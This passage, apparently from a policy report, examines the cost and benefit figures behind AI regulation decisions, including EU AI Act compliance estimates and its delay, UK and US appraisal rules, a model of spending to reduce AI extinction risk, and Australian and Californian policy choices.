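Mueller was less careful about what the figure means. It applies to a firm that starts with no quality system, and most of it is a one-off cost. He calculates that it would take 40 percent of the profits of a business with €10 million in turnover, which implies profits of about €1 million. Spreading the set-up cost over five years reduces the burden to about €137,000 a year, or 14 percent of profits, which is still a lot for one product.

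The evidence behind these numbers is thin. They come mainly from two interviews with one health software specialist at Philips, who described what medical device rules cost. When the researchers showed his estimates to a workshop, six of the eleven people who answered thought they were the most realistic. The German AI Association later made a similar estimate, putting the cost at €300,000 a year in 2025, according to the references in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

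The Commission left almost all the cost of quality systems out of its total. Its staff explained in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that most companies making AI systems already had one, so including the cost would be "misleading". That is plausible for makers of lifts or medical devices, but less so for a start-up selling software that ranks job applicants. If 1,000 such start-ups had to set up a quality system, together they would pay €193 million to €330 million, which is comparable to the Commission's whole estimate for a year.

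*What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) points out that the Commission excluded some of the study's cost categories from its assessment, which the Center for Data Innovation apparently missed. The Center attacked the Commission with an inflated total when it could have made the better criticism that the official total was too low.

The inflated estimate remained in use. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, questioned the 10 percent assumption and asked for a substitute impact assessment in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (Voss, 2022). He used the Center's figures for the share of the economy and for lost profits. The Parliament Magazine article, which cites several sources from 2025, still has the €31 billion figure in its headline and lists the Commission's study among its references.

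### What Europe hopes to gain from AI

In its 2021 assessment, the Commission took its main figures for AI's benefits from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consultancy. McKinsey predicted that companies adopting AI quickly would gain about 122 percent in economic value by 2030, while slow adopters could lose around 23 percent of their cash flow. Officials used these figures to argue that Europe needed faster adoption, which the figures support. Officials then argued that regulation would help by making people trust AI, but the figures have no bearing on that claim.

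By 2024 the emphasis had moved to competitiveness. That September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, wrote a report for the Commission on why Europe's economy was falling behind. He attributed much of the productivity gap with the United States to technology companies. His best-known figure, €750 billion to €800 billion a year, is the extra investment he thought Europe needed in everything from energy to defence, not an estimate of AI's value.

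Draghi criticised the burden of digital regulation. He cited an academic estimate that the EU's data protection law had raised the cost of data by about 20 percent for European firms compared with American ones. Even if the estimate is right, it does not show what the AI Act would cost, because the two laws impose different duties. A year later he called for a pause in the Act's high-risk rules until Europe better understood their drawbacks.

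The largest figure in the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, €200 billion, is also an amount of spending. The Commission wanted to mobilise that sum for AI, and companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of it. Reading these figures as AI's contribution to the economy would confuse investment with economic gains, as a headline did when it described Britain's £47 billion forecast as an investment plan. In October the Commission added the Apply AI Strategy, which promotes AI in industry and public services and aims for 75 percent of EU businesses to use AI by 2030.

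To decide whether to delay the high-risk rules, the Commission needed to know how much compliance would cost on the original date, how much less it would cost later, and how much harm the rules would have prevented during the delay. Neither strategy's figures were enough to make that decision.

### The savings from the omnibus

The European Commission published its amendments on 19 November 2025 as part of a package of changes to digital laws. The EU calls a proposal that amends many rules at once an omnibus. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) gives "initial estimates" of €297.2 million to €433.2 million in savings, but does not specify whether this is a yearly amount or a total.

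The estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million are probably yearly, because the measure that accounts for most of them is estimated per year. Eunews (2025) reports that the Commission expected at least €225 million a year from extending small firms' privileges to small mid-caps, companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized. These companies could keep simpler technical documentation and run a quality system suited to their size. This leaves no more than €72 million to €208 million a year for everything else, including the delay, so the delay accounts for a minority of the estimated savings even though it dominated public debate.

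The European Commission expected the whole digital package to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. The AI savings make up 18 to 26 percent of that if they are yearly and run for three years, or 6 to 9 percent if they are a one-off total.

The €225 million saving is hard to reconcile with the 2021 estimate. At €6,000 to €7,000 per high-risk system, companies could save that much only if the law exempted 32,000 to 37,500 systems a year from all the costs the Commission had counted. On the 2021 assumptions, that is nearly every new high-risk system in Europe, and small mid-caps make only some of them. The saving is easier to explain if quality management systems are expensive, since cutting their cost could then save a few thousand companies €225 million in total, but that would mean the Commission's 2021 total was much too low.

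Another possible reason is that the Act grew during negotiations. Lawmakers added a duty on every company that supplies or uses AI to make sure its staff understand it well enough, whether or not the AI is high-risk. The omnibus would replace this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training. Any saving from that change would come from removing a cost that the 2021 assessment did not include.

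### No impact assessment

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the omnibus. It argued that the amendments were technical, that politicians had already agreed the underlying rules, and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". Instead, its staff wrote a working document on the reasons for the changes and the likely savings, using existing data, the 2021 assessment and consultations with businesses and others. A call for evidence in the autumn drew 513 responses, and 106 small and medium-sized firms answered a separate survey.

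The Commission seems to have had options to compare, such as a delay of six months or two years, a delay for small companies only, or a delay for uses that still lacked technical standards. These would have differed in their costs, in whom they left unprotected, and for how long. By contrast, for the Cloud and AI Development Act, a proposal to strengthen Europe's cloud and AI industry, Commission staff produced an *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) in at least two parts.

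The omnibus also has the same gap as the 2021 assessment. The Commission estimated what businesses would save but put no value on the protection people would lose during the delay. It expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the same systems would eventually have to meet the same requirements. But a requirement that may not start until December 2027 would not help someone whom a biased hiring system rejects early that year.

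In late November 2025, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several earlier urgent proposals, including an omnibus on companies' environmental and human rights duties. The Commission had not properly justified skipping its usual steps, such as impact assessments and wide consultation. The finding did not cover the AI omnibus, but the same objection applies to it because it postpones protections without assessing the effects.

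### Waiting for the standards

The best argument for delaying the Act does not depend on an estimate of AI's economic value. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but does not define how accurate a hiring tool or a brain scanner must be. European standards bodies are supposed to turn such requirements into technical tests. A company that follows the resulting harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the law.

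In November 2025, nine months before most of the requirements were due to start, the standards were not ready. Some governments had also not chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules or the organisations that would assess products. The Commission warned that these delays could significantly raise compliance costs and slow innovation. A company would have had to guess what the law required, perhaps pay for outside advice, and redo the work if the standards differed from its guess.

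The missing standards also affect who can check a system. Under the 2021 proposal, a company selling remote facial recognition could assess its own system if it followed harmonised standards. Without them, it needed an independent assessor. Renda and colleagues warned in 2021 that assessors with the right skills were "in extremely short supply", and experts told them the standards would take several years.

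A rough calculation shows how this argument could justify a delay. If standards saved €5,000 per system in advice and repeated work, then with 38,000 new high-risk systems a year, waiting for the standards would save €190 million over the first year. The Commission could have compared that saving with the harm likely to occur during the delay. Such an estimate would have been uncertain, but unlike a forecast of AI's contribution to GDP, it would have helped to show whether the delay was worthwhile.

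One weakness of the argument is that European companies help write the standards through national standards bodies, and some of them would benefit from a later start. The Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. Slow work on the standards would therefore have postponed these rules, though not past the deadlines.

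Missing standards also don't justify every change in the omnibus. Under the original Act, a company with an AI system in a high-risk area can conclude that the system is exempt because it only does narrow or preparatory tasks, but must then register it in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this duty, although companies don't need a technical standard to register. Without this registration, journalists and regulators would find it harder to see which companies had exempted themselves.

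### The objections and the final dates

Shortly before the Commission published the package, more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions called it the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Their criticism covered data protection as well as AI. On AI, critics objected most to the delay and to weaker duties on companies. The law firm Taylor Wessing calls the removal of the staff training duty one of the most controversial changes.

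The EU's data protection bodies raised narrower concerns about the omnibus, which would give the Commission's AI Office power over many systems built on general-purpose models. According to Taylor Wessing, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor worried that this power could impede independent supervision of how EU institutions use AI. They also wanted national data protection authorities to be directly involved when companies test AI in EU-run trial schemes. The Commission estimated that the AI Office would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff for its new tasks, whereas in 2021 officials had expected all European coordination of the Act to take about ten.

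The EU has since adopted the AI omnibus, as AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes in its guidance. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states had agreed in May 2026 to drop the link to standards and fix the dates:

| High-risk AI | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

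Fixed dates let companies plan and remove the incentive to work slowly on the standards. But if the standards are late again, the requirements will start without them.

The delay of 12 or 16 months eliminates some of the Act's costs and benefits and postpones the rest. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the requirements start, unless their makers change the design significantly. A hiring system that goes on sale in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but now it may never have to. If so, its maker saves the compliance cost permanently, and the people it screens may go without the Act's protection for as long as employers keep using it.

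## What a cost-benefit test of safety rules has to count

Postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules saves companies money and leaves some people unprotected for longer. A cost-benefit test should compare those two effects and leave out the total value of AI to Europe.

Totals are misleading for harms too. Campaigners who compare all the damage AI might do with the cost of one law assume that the law would prevent all of that damage.

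### A rule that delays AI by a year

Suppose a safety rule made every British firm adopt AI one year later than it otherwise would. The UK government's formula for its £117 billion forecast also gives the cost of the delay:

1. Adoption in 2030 is what it would have been in 2029, which is 5% × (47 ÷ 5)^(5/10) = 15.3%, not 19.2%.
2. Firms have then reached 15.3 ÷ 47 = 32.6% of their 2034 adoption, not 40.8%.
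3. The gain is 32.6% of 10.1%, or 3.3% of output, not 4.1%.
4. On output of £2,840 billion, that is about £94 billion, not £117 billion.

The rule costs about £23 billion in 2030 (£23.6 billion without intermediate rounding), a fifth of the headline figure. This illustration assumes a harsh rule. A law requiring a few developers to test their most powerful models would not stop an accountant from buying a chatbot already on sale.

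Suppose the rule also reduces the probability of a catastrophe that would cost Britain a year's output, or £2,840 billion. Each percentage point of reduction is worth 1 percent of that, or £28.4 billion. The rule therefore pays for itself in 2030 if it cuts the probability by about 0.8 percentage points, for example from 2 percent to 1.2 percent.

| DSIT's adoption scenario | Gain from AI in 2030 | Cost of a one-year delay | Cut in the probability that would pay for it |
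|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | £55bn | £9.0bn | 0.3 points |
| Medium | £117bn | £23.6bn | 0.8 points |
| Rapid | £140bn | £31.1bn | 1.1 points |

The headline figure and the cost of delay can move in opposite directions. Removing the gains that DSIT's formula counts twice lowers the headline figure from £117 billion to £97 billion but raises the cost of the delay to about £26 billion.

The example leaves out later years. Firms would still be a year behind in 2034, when the loss under the formula would be roughly £60 billion, and the rule might also prevent harm in each of those years. The example also leaves out who gains and who loses, and it assumes that the rule does nothing to raise trust in AI. If greater trust recovered half of the lost year, the cost in 2030 would fall to about £12 billion.

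The largest omission is the value of the lives lost. Suppose officials valued each prevented death at £2 million, a round number for illustration, and the catastrophe would kill all 69 million people in Britain. The loss would be £138 trillion, and the rule would break even if it cut the probability of the catastrophe by 0.017 percentage points, or about one in 6,000.

### Break-even analysis

These thresholds are examples of break-even analysis. An analyst who can price a rule's costs but not its benefits works out how large the benefits would have to be to cover the costs, and then asks whether benefits of that size are plausible. For a rule that makes a disaster less likely, the calculation is:

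reduction in probability needed = cost of the rule ÷ cost of the disaster

Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents the method as a way for analysts to help politicians make what is ultimately a value judgment. A minister still has to decide whether a testing law could plausibly lower the risk by 0.8 points, but that is a much narrower question than how much AI safety is worth.

British officials have used break-even analysis on the bill that ministers later chose for their powers over AI developers. DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) is the bill's impact assessment. The priced costs exceeded the priced benefits, so officials indicated how much benefit the bill would need to break even, and they expected fewer cyber attacks to make it worthwhile overall. The assessment dates from November 2025, eleven months before the AI amendment,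 so it can't have covered those powers. But it shows that the department knew how to deal with unpriced security benefits, which it had left out of the totals in its 2023 assessment of AI regulation.

### The British guidance

The UK Treasury's *Green Book* (2026) sets out rules for comparing policy options, which officials must apply in regulatory impact assessments. Officials compare each option with business as usual, normally over ten years for a regulation.

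They are also not supposed to compare options by their effect on GDP or GVA, because the Treasury considers most proposals too small to have a perceptible effect on the whole economy. Forecasts of AI's value can still appear in the rationale for a policy, so an impact assessment could legitimately cite the £120 billion figure at the start and then leave it out of the comparison. The one-year-delay example breaks this rule, but the Treasury's reason hardly applies to it, since a loss of 0.8 percent of national output would be perceptible.

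The guidance on rare disasters is sensible but brief. Officials should consider "tail risks", meaning unlikely outcomes with extreme costs, in proportion to their importance. The Treasury warns that common ways of showing uncertainty, including the P90 (the value that costs have a 10 percent chance of exceeding), often miss these risks. For example, a technology might have a 99 percent chance of doing no harm and a 1 percent chance of destroying £2,840 billion. Its P90 cost would be zero, even though its expected cost, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, would be £28.4 billion.

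Officials who can't put a price on a benefit should count it in other units or, if they can't do that, describe it in words. They should also calculate "switching values", the Treasury's name for break-even points, and explain whether the benefit is likely to be large enough to reach them. An option whose priced costs exceed its priced benefits can still be good value.

The Treasury treats national security, including cyber security and public safety, as generally impossible to price. Officials usually assess defence proposals by finding the cheapest option that meets the objective. They could treat frontier AI the same way. Ministers would set the objective, such as preventing the release of any model that helps amateurs make biological weapons, and economists would compare the cost of ways to meet it.

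UK officials reduce the value of future costs and benefits by 3.5 percent a year, which includes 1.0 percent for "catastrophic risk", according to the government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting. That 1.0 percent is a general allowance for economic risk and for disruptions unconnected with the proposal, such as natural disasters, and isn't a forecast about AI. It stays the same whether or not a safety rule works, so officials have to count any reduction in risk separately.

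### The American guidance

American agencies follow Circular A-4, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Biden administration rewrote it in 2023, and the rewrite applied to proposed rules from March 2024. OMB withdrew the rewrite in February 2025, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records, and restored the 2003 version.

The 2003 circular recommends break-even analysis, which it calls threshold analysis, when unpriced effects are likely to matter. For rules with yearly effects of $1 billion or more, agencies should also estimate how likely different outcomes are. The return to the 2003 circular matters more for distant harms, because it uses higher discount rates than the 2023 version. Preventing $100 of damage in thirty years is worth $55 today at the 2023 rate of 2 percent, but $41 at 3 percent or $13 at 7 percent, the two rates used in 2003.

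Critics have long complained that unpriced benefits have little influence in practice. The Center for Effective Government's *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis* objected to a draft that warned agencies not to use such benefits as "trump cards" against large measured costs. The Center concluded that agencies would need to put a price on any benefit they wanted counted.

A rule can now pass the cost-benefit test and still exceed a separate limit on costs. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025), which also ordered the return to the 2003 circular, requires an agency proposing a regulation to identify at least ten others for repeal, and it caps the total cost of each agency's new rules. Suppose an AI rule cost companies $100 million a year and prevented $1 billion of harm. The agency would still have to find $100 million of savings from old rules, because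 the prevented harm would not help it meet the cap.

The order exempts national security regulations and any others the budget director chooses. A rule against AI-designed weapons might therefore be exempt from the cap, while a rule against biased hiring software probably would not be. The order binds agencies but not Congress, so lawmakers could require an AI safety rule whatever it cost.

### What governments have counted so far

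No government appears to have published an estimate of the total cost of AI harms. The closest thing is the FBI's count of AI-related fraud, which first appeared in the 2025 edition of its annual internet crime report. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* cites 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4 percent of all reported losses from cyber-enabled crime.

The true figure could be much higher. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI confirmed the use of AI in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, and many victims may not recognise a cloned voice or a fake video. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's number, and the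 group's estimate for all online crime exceeds the FBI's by roughly the same multiple. If the group scaled up the FBI's count, it adjusted for victims who never complain but not for those who complain without knowing that AI was involved.

But the $893 million is also a total, which includes money that some victims would have lost to an ordinary phone call. To judge a rule against voice cloning, officials would need to know how much extra fraud cloning causes and how much of that the rule would stop.

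GDP statistics would barely register these fraud losses, because fraud moves money from one person to another without using up much output. The UK government advises officials to count the victim's loss and ignore the thief's gain, so an appraisal that follows this advice would include losses that a growth forecast leaves out.

Britain has estimates of what cyber attacks cost, but not of AI's part in them. The UK government's *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* (2025) puts the cost at £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5 percent of GDP. SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025) reports that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, thinks one attack on critical infrastructure could temporarily add more than £30 billion to government borrowing. The two figures can't be added together, because extra borrowing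 is not the same as lost output.

Even so, the £14.7 billion a year that cyber attacks cost Britain is a useful figure to compare with the cost of a safety rule. A rule that delayed all AI adoption by a year would cost more in 2030 than all cyber attacks in Britain cost now, so preventing cyber attacks alone could not justify it. A rule costing £100 million a year would only have to prevent 0.7 percent of the damage from cyber attacks to cover its cost.

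### Jones's calculation

Statistics on past losses are little help in valuing the prevention of a catastrophe that has never happened. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to estimate what preventing one would be worth. He starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies are willing to spend to prevent one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. At that valuation, spending a little over 5 percent of GDP a year for twenty years would be justified if it removed the whole risk.

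In his model, people choose how much to consume and how much to spend on lowering a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. They should keep spending until the next dollar buys no more safety than it is worth, which gives this condition:

share of income spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

With cautious numbers, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent. The 0.01 means that spending 1 percent more lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. The 180 is $10 million divided by average yearly consumption of about $56,000.

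Jones then makes the effectiveness of spending depend on how much people have already spent. In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent and arrives after ten years. Half of it can't be removed at any price, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves what is left of the rest:

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^(years' worth of GDP spent)

He concludes that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years to reduce the risk, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in 33 percent of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

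These shares are too large by his own valuation. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years uses up 1.58 years of GDP. By his formula, that lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. He values a remaining life, ten years from now, at about 120 years of consumption, so cutting the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth 0.4 years of GDP, about a quarter of what it would cost Americans. The likely cause is a mismatch of units, since the model measures the value of life in years of income but spending in decades of income.

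The last two columns below are recalculated from his inputs, and the same problem appears in every row.

| Assumption | Jones's optimum, share of GDP each year | Total spent, in years of GDP | Value of the risk removed, in years of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
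| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 3.0 | 1.6 |

Putting both sides in the same units has the same effect in the baseline as dividing the risk by ten, and Jones notes that spending would be zero at a risk of 0.1 percent. With his other assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. In the corrected model, a 5 percent risk justifies spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year.

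So heavy spending is still justified if the risk is as high as many AI researchers think. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though the survey was not limited to risk over the next ten years. Cheap measures can pass the test at much lower risks. A programme costing a ten-thousandth of American GDP, about $3 billion, would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by roughly one in a million.

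Slowing AI can also lead to deaths by delaying cures. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) calculates how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10 percent a year. He gets 33 percent if extra consumption loses its value slowly as people get richer, but 2 percent or less if it loses its value faster. If AI also halved death rates by curing cancer and heart disease, people would accept a risk of about 25 percent even in the second case. A test that counts the lives a safety rule might save should therefore also count the patients who would wait longer for a cure.

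### Guessed probabilities and implicit zeros

An obvious objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. A column in DT Next calls Jones's inputs on the chance of extinction "estimates, or guesstimates". No one can check them against past extinctions, and a survey of experts measures only opinion.

Estimates of how well safety measures work are even weaker. Researchers at least have a view on how dangerous AI is, but no data support Jones's assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. A rule could even raise the risk, for instance by moving development to countries with less careful companies.

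Multiplying guesses also produces numbers, such as "0.83 percentage points", that look more exact than they are. The UK government similarly warns that estimated probabilities can introduce "spurious accuracy" in one advanced method of appraisal. When the possible loss is the whole population, the result depends almost entirely on the guessed probability. For example, someone who asserts that a rule prevents a one-in-6,000 chance of extinction can justify delaying AI across the British economy for a year.

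The reply is that leaving the risk out is also a guess, and a worse one. If officials add up compliance costs but give no value to avoiding catastrophe, they get the same total as if they were certain the rule would prevent no catastrophes. The Treasury accepts this reasoning for ordinary dangers. It requires officials to value small changes in the risk of death because omitting them would "effectively treat human safety as having zero value".

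The reply is right about the totals, but it doesn't show that any particular probability is sound. Break-even analysis avoids some of this difficulty because officials can publish the threshold and let others argue about whether a rule would meet it. Even people who distrust every estimate of the risk should decide differently if the threshold is one in a million than if it is 5 percent.

The British Treasury considers it impossible to say how likely different climate scenarios are, so it requires officials to test long-lived projects against warming of both 2°C and 4°C. Officials could test an AI rule the same way, against one future in which models stay near their present abilities and another in which models can improve themselves without human direction.

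## Testing whether the figures changed decisions

A cost-benefit test can show what ministers should have compared, but not what persuaded them. If a figure for AI's economic value changed a decision, three things should be true:

1. Ministers had the figure before they decided.
2. They used it in their reasoning about that decision, and not only in speeches about AI in general.
3. They would plausibly have decided something else if the figure had been very different.

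Dates usually settle the first point, and documents can help with the second. Nobody can observe the third directly, since a government makes each decision only once. But it helps to find a government that used one figure for different decisions, as California did, or one that changed its policy while its figures stayed large, as Australia did.

### Australia's A$116 billion

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk uses of AI, including testing, risk management and transparency. The summary of its paper *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* describes the existing regulatory system as "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Fifteen months later the government dropped the proposal.

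In between, in August 2025, the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic policy, published an interim report. Information Age reported the Commission's advice to pause work on the guardrails alongside its estimate that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. The order of events makes it look as if the estimate helped defeat the guardrails.

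The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the final report, explains the calculation. The Commission started from Daron Acemoglu's low estimate for the United States and changed two of his assumptions:

1. AI could affect 20 percent of tasks, and using it would be profitable for 70 percent of those. That is 14 percent of economic activity. Acemoglu had assumed 23 percent would be profitable, which gives 4.6 percent.
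2. AI saves 21.5 percent of the labour on each task. In half of its uses it saves only labour, which accounts for 53 percent of income, so productivity rises by 11.4 percent. In the other half it saves equipment and office space too, so productivity rises by the full 21.5 percent. The average is 16.4 percent.
3. Total factor productivity therefore rises by 14% × 16.4% = 2.3%.
4. Firms then invest in more capital, which raises labour productivity by 2.3% ÷ 0.53 = 4.3%.
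5. Australia's GDP was A$2.67 trillion in 2023–24, and 4.3 percent of that is about A$116 billion.

The first change matters most:

| Assumptions | Rise in total factor productivity | Extra GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.5% | A$26bn |
| Acemoglu's, with the Commission's gain per task | 0.8% | A$38bn |
| Acemoglu's, with the Commission's share of profitable tasks | 1.6% | A$81bn |
| The Commission's | 2.3% | A$116bn |

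The middle rows are recalculations. The 70 percent is the average of 50 percent for AI tools that firms build themselves and 90 percent for tools they buy ready-made. The Commission makes a good case for a high number by noting that a chatbot subscription costs about A$40 a month, while a 1 percent gain in an average worker's productivity is worth A$150. But the Commission assumes that firms will adopt AI within ten years wherever it is profitable, and its estimate, like the British forecast, relies mostly on evidence from early models.

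The phrase "over the next decade" is misleading because the A$116 billion, which is 4.3 percent of a single year's GDP, is the yearly gain Australia would reach after ten years. If the gain grew by the same amount each year, the ten-year total would be A$638 billion.

The estimate also does not include what the guardrails would cost. The Commission acknowledges that it could not directly estimate the effects of AI reforms. If high-risk uses produced a tenth of AI's gains and the guardrails deterred a tenth of those uses, the loss would be 1 percent of A$116 billion, or about A$1.2 billion a year, which could be weighed against the harm the guardrails prevented. The Commission made no such estimate. It cited studies of the EU's data protection law, which found that the law halved the number of new apps entering the market and cut technology venture investment by 24 percent relative to the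 United States. Those studies do measure the effects of regulation, but of a different law, and the Commission notes that most of the evidence covers only the short term.

The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* criticises the projections for ignoring the costs of misuse and regulatory failure. The Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) had recommended weighing expected harm against the expected cost of regulation, but the Commission's 2025 report did not estimate either.

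### Did the estimate matter?

The Commission had reached most of its view before it had the estimate. In that 2024 submission, ten months before the interim report, it argued that the government should rely on existing law first, amend it where necessary, and pass new rules only if their benefits exceeded their costs. On that basis it ruled out a single AI law for the whole economy, and it cited no dollar figure. Its advice later hardened. In 2024 it would consider a lighter "framework" law, but by August 2025 it wanted all work on mandatory guardrails to pause until agencies had looked for gaps in existing law.

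The Commission's objections to the guardrails don't depend on the A$116 billion figure either. It thought they would duplicate existing rules, treat every general-purpose model above an unspecified threshold as high-risk, and regulate companies' procedures instead of the harm itself. It called even the A$26 billion gain "sizeable", so it would probably have given the same advice with the lower number.

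Ministers knew about the estimate. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, cited it in a speech on 21 October 2025 (Charlton 2025, *2025 AI Leadership Summit*). He said AI had the potential to add A$116 billion "if we get this right". The Commission had described gains above that level as likely, so Charlton was presenting its cautious estimate as conditional on good policy. He used the figure to answer the first of three questions, how Australia could benefit economically. To answer the third, how to manage AI's risks, he relied on the strength of existing laws.

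Six weeks later, the government published its decision in the *National AI Plan* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The government would rely on existing laws, update them where needed, and set up an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) call the decision on guardrails "a major reversal" and put the institute's funding at A$30 million. The plan mentions neither the A$116 billion nor the Productivity Commission. Its economic figures are mostly about investment, such as A$10 billion for data centres in 2024.

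Charlton co-signed the plan's foreword, so the estimate may still have been on his mind. But the government had quoted large figures before, when it favoured guardrails:

| Date | Figure the government cited | Its position on mandatory guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | A$170bn to A$600bn a year by 2030, from AI and automation | Considering them |
| September 2024 | A$45bn to A$115bn a year by 2030, from generative AI | Proposing them |
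| October 2025 | A$116bn a year after ten years | Six weeks from dropping them |

Higgins and Pettigrove report that the first figure comes from the government's response to a consultation. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* confirms that the government was then considering mandatory rules. The second figure is an estimate by the Tech Council, an industry body. In a press release that Scimex reproduces, the government quotes the Tech Council's range and continues, "That's why earlier this year the government appointed an AI expert group". That group's work led to the proposed guardrails.

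If large forecasts made Australian ministers reluctant to regulate, the ministers should have been most reluctant in January 2024, but they weren't. This makes it hard to argue that the size of the forecast drove the decision, though it isn't conclusive, because ministers may trust an independent commission more than an industry body.

The Commission's final report could not have affected the plan, because it is dated 10 December 2025, eight days after the plan came out. In it, the Commission kept the A$116 billion estimate, welcomed the government's reliance on existing law, and advised using AI-specific regulation only as a last resort.

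In July 2026 the government nevertheless announced Australian Standards for AI, which it expects to put into law in early 2027 (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*). These will make large data centres pay for their own new power supply and will protect artists whose work companies want to use for training. They are not the old guardrails, and they do little about dangerous models. Still, ministers who had heard that AI was worth A$116 billion were willing to regulate the industry when voters' electricity bills were at stake.

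### California's 32 companies

On 29 September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from large AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm. Developers would also have needed a way to turn their models off. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) points out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California.

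Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and his office cited the same 32 companies. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It leaves out SB 1047's requirement for developers to be able to turn their models off, and the state board that SB 1047 would have created to oversee frontier models.

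The figure of 32 is a count of companies and doesn't measure their value or what a law would cost them. SB 1047 covered only large, expensive models, so it would probably have applied to just a few of the 32.

The number can also support either decision. A state with 32 leading AI companies has more to lose from a bad law, but also more influence over how those companies behave. A law on frontier models would do much less for public safety in a state with no frontier developers.

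Newsom's stated reasons for the veto don't depend on the count. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. According to Fortune (2024), he wanted a future bill to focus on high-risk uses. Michigan Public (2024) reports that he also called the requirements stringent and a potential burden on the state's leading AI companies. SB 53 also concentrates on the largest models, which suggests that the burden mattered more to him than the narrow scope. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, complained in a statement on the California State Senate website that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

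The size of the industry may still have influenced Newsom's decisions to veto SB 1047 and sign SB 53. A governor might have a limit on how burdensome an AI law can be, and set it lower because the industry is large. SB 1047 could have been above that limit and SB 53 below it. California's experience does rule out the simpler claim that a governor with a big AI industry will reject safety laws. Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills in the weeks before the veto.

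Comparing California with Colorado gives some support to the idea of a limit. Colorado, which has a much smaller AI industry, passed a broad law covering high-risk AI in May 2024, four months before Newsom's veto, though it later delayed the law's start date. This is weak evidence because it compares only two states, which also differ in many other ways.

### The British, American and European figures compared

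The same three questions apply to the figures from Britain, the United States and the EU:

| Figure | Who made it, and for whom | What it measures | Main known error | Route into policy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: £11.8bn | Perspective Economics, for the government | Value added by the AI sector in 2024 | Relabelled work inflates its growth | Public justification | Ministers kept postponing a frontier AI bill |
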